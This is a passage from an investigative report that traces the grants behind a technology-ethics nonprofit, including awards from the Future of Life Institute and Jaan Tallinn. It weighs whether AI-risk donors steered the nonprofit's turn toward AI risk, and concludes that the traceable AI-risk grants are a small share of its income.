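It is also unclear how the money reached the centre. FLI's *2023 Grants* page lists 16 recipients, but Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* page counts only four grants in FLI's tax return for that year. FLI must have paid many of the 16 by other routes. In 2024, for instance, it gave $2.47 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for projects at several other organisations, according to Siviq. That foundation paid the centre $752,912 in 2023, which was large enough to include FLI's $500,000. If it did, Grantable's total for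 the centre already counts the FLI grant under the foundation's name.

FLI's itemised grants for 2024 do not include the centre.

### Jaan Tallinn

The other AI-risk grant came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety groups. Tallinn gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises rounds of grant recommendations. In each round, the funders and recommenders estimate how much good additional money would do at each organisation, and the fund uses those estimates to calculate the recommended grants.

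The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records for its 2025 round list $468,000 from Tallinn for the centre's general support. The grant was mid-sized for that round; Tallinn's larger awards included $1.64 million for the AI Policy Institute and $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

The fund does not list the centre in any earlier round, going back to 2019, or in the 2026 round. It does not say when Tallinn paid the 2025 grant. In its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, for an earlier round, the fund warned that some recommended grants might not happen if they proved difficult to complete. The centre may have received the money after June 2025, in a fiscal year for which no return is public yet.

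The sources of the two AI-risk grants are connected, because Tallinn has been a director of FLI since at least 2014, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page. FLI also took part in one of the fund's 2023 rounds, where it is listed as a source for four grants. None of those went to the centre, so FLI apparently chose it separately.

### Two other possible funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of work on AI risk. It is not among the centre's 25 largest funders listed on Grantable, the smallest of which gave $25,000. It could still have funded the centre, because it has made some grants through an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Coefficient Giving's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, joined Tallinn as a funder in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, which did not include the centre.

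Ford now supports AI work through Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the coalition's aim as aligning technology with democratic values. The first recipients include the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, at $500,000 each. That aim is closer to the aims of the centre's earlier donors than to FLI's. Support from Humanity AI would therefore be weak evidence that AI-risk donors influence the centre, and it would have come years after the centre turned to AI risk.

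### How much of the income can be traced

Grantable lists $10.0 million in grants to the centre for 2020 to 2025. The centre reported $23.6 million in contributions for fiscal 2021 to 2025, so these grants make up at most about 42% of that total. The true share is probably lower, since some of the 2020 grants belong to fiscal 2020. Including that year's contributions lowers the share to 35%.

The compilation is also incomplete. Cause IQ lists $312,750 from Fidelity's donor-advised fund programme and $100,000 from the Knight Foundation, but neither funder appears among the largest on Grantable. Impala, another charity database, lists a 2024 grant of more than $471,000, while the largest on Grantable for that year is $225,000. Adding these three amounts would still leave more than half of the contributions for fiscal 2021 to 2025 untraced.

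Even when a grant can be traced to a funder, the original donor may be unknown. The largest funder in Grantable's list is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which gave $1.85 million. National Philanthropic Trust, a sponsor of donor-advised funds, gave $860,000. These two and five similar organisations among the top 25 supplied $3.6 million, or 36% of the total. Some of that may be the community foundations' own money, but much of it probably came from donors whose names are not public.

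The remaining $6.4 million equals 27% of contributions for fiscal 2021 to 2025. Adding Knight's funding and the two AI-risk grants would raise the share with publicly known donors to 32%, if all three belong to those years and none is already in the total.

Contributions are hardest to trace for fiscal 2023, when they jumped to $9.61 million. The six largest grants that Grantable lists for calendar 2023 total $3.15 million, and some of them may fall in the following fiscal year. Four of the six, worth $1.85 million, came from community foundations or sponsors of donor-advised funds.

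The $4.9 million in non-cash gifts probably made up much of the rest. Foundations and sponsors usually give cash, so most of the non-cash gifts probably came directly from individuals, whose gifts funders' records do not cover.

On its *Team and Board* page, the centre thanks "generous lead supporters" and shows their logos, but gives no amounts or dates. The supporters listed in 2021 included Open Society, Omidyar, Newmark, Ford, Knight and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, according to InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center.

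### Did AI-risk donors steer the centre?

InfluenceWatch's profile of the centre emphasises its support from "left-of-center" foundations, but most of the large ones it names had stopped giving by the time the centre turned to AI risk. The suspicion that AI-risk donors steered the centre concerns different funders. The best evidence for it is FLI's stated purpose, which was to fund policy work on AI and a more consistent message among people worried about extinction. When FLI gave the money, Harris had already signed its letter or was about to.

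The phrase "messaging cohesion" is ambiguous. FLI may have wanted the centre to adopt the existential-risk community's message. Or it may have wanted help from an organisation that had reached tens of millions of people through *The Social Dilemma*, at a time when AI safety groups were new to mass publicity. In that case FLI was paying the centre to influence other campaigners. A grant agreement or a report from the centre to FLI might show which it wanted, but neither is public.

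The two organisations also shared a communications firm, Bryson Gillette. According to Siviq, FLI paid the firm $1.12 million in 2024, when it was also the centre's largest contractor. Sharing a firm could have made it easier to coordinate their messages. But the centre had hired Bryson Gillette before it took up AI, so FLI's grant does not explain why the centre chose the firm.

The timing of the grants makes it less likely that these donors caused the turn to AI risk. Even if FLI made its award between the insiders' calls in January 2023 and the talk in March, the award's stated purpose suggests that the centre was already working on AI or had decided to. Tallinn's grant followed about two years later. Neither donor has a recorded grant to the centre before 2023, so any earlier influence would have had to come through conversations or private promises.

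FLI could more plausibly have influenced what the centre did next. Its $500,000 grant was about 5% of contributions if the centre counted it in fiscal 2023, but 15% if it counted it in fiscal 2024, when total gifts were much smaller. A charity would notice losing a donor of that size. Still, the centre had ample reserves by June 2023 and could have refused conditions it disliked.

The centre's later work only partly fits FLI's aims. Both want international limits on AI that could escape human control, but the centre has also put much of its effort into the problem of chatbots that exploit users' attachment. Extinction has not become the centre's main subject, if that was what FLI hoped for.

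The dates of the known grants fit the centre's own account of the turn, but those grants are a small part of its income. The FLI and Tallinn grants together equal about 5% of contributions for fiscal 2023 to 2025, or less if the centre counted either in another year. Other AI-risk donors may have given anonymously. If they gave all of the $4.9 million in non-cash gifts, for example, the share from AI-risk donors would be about 32%.
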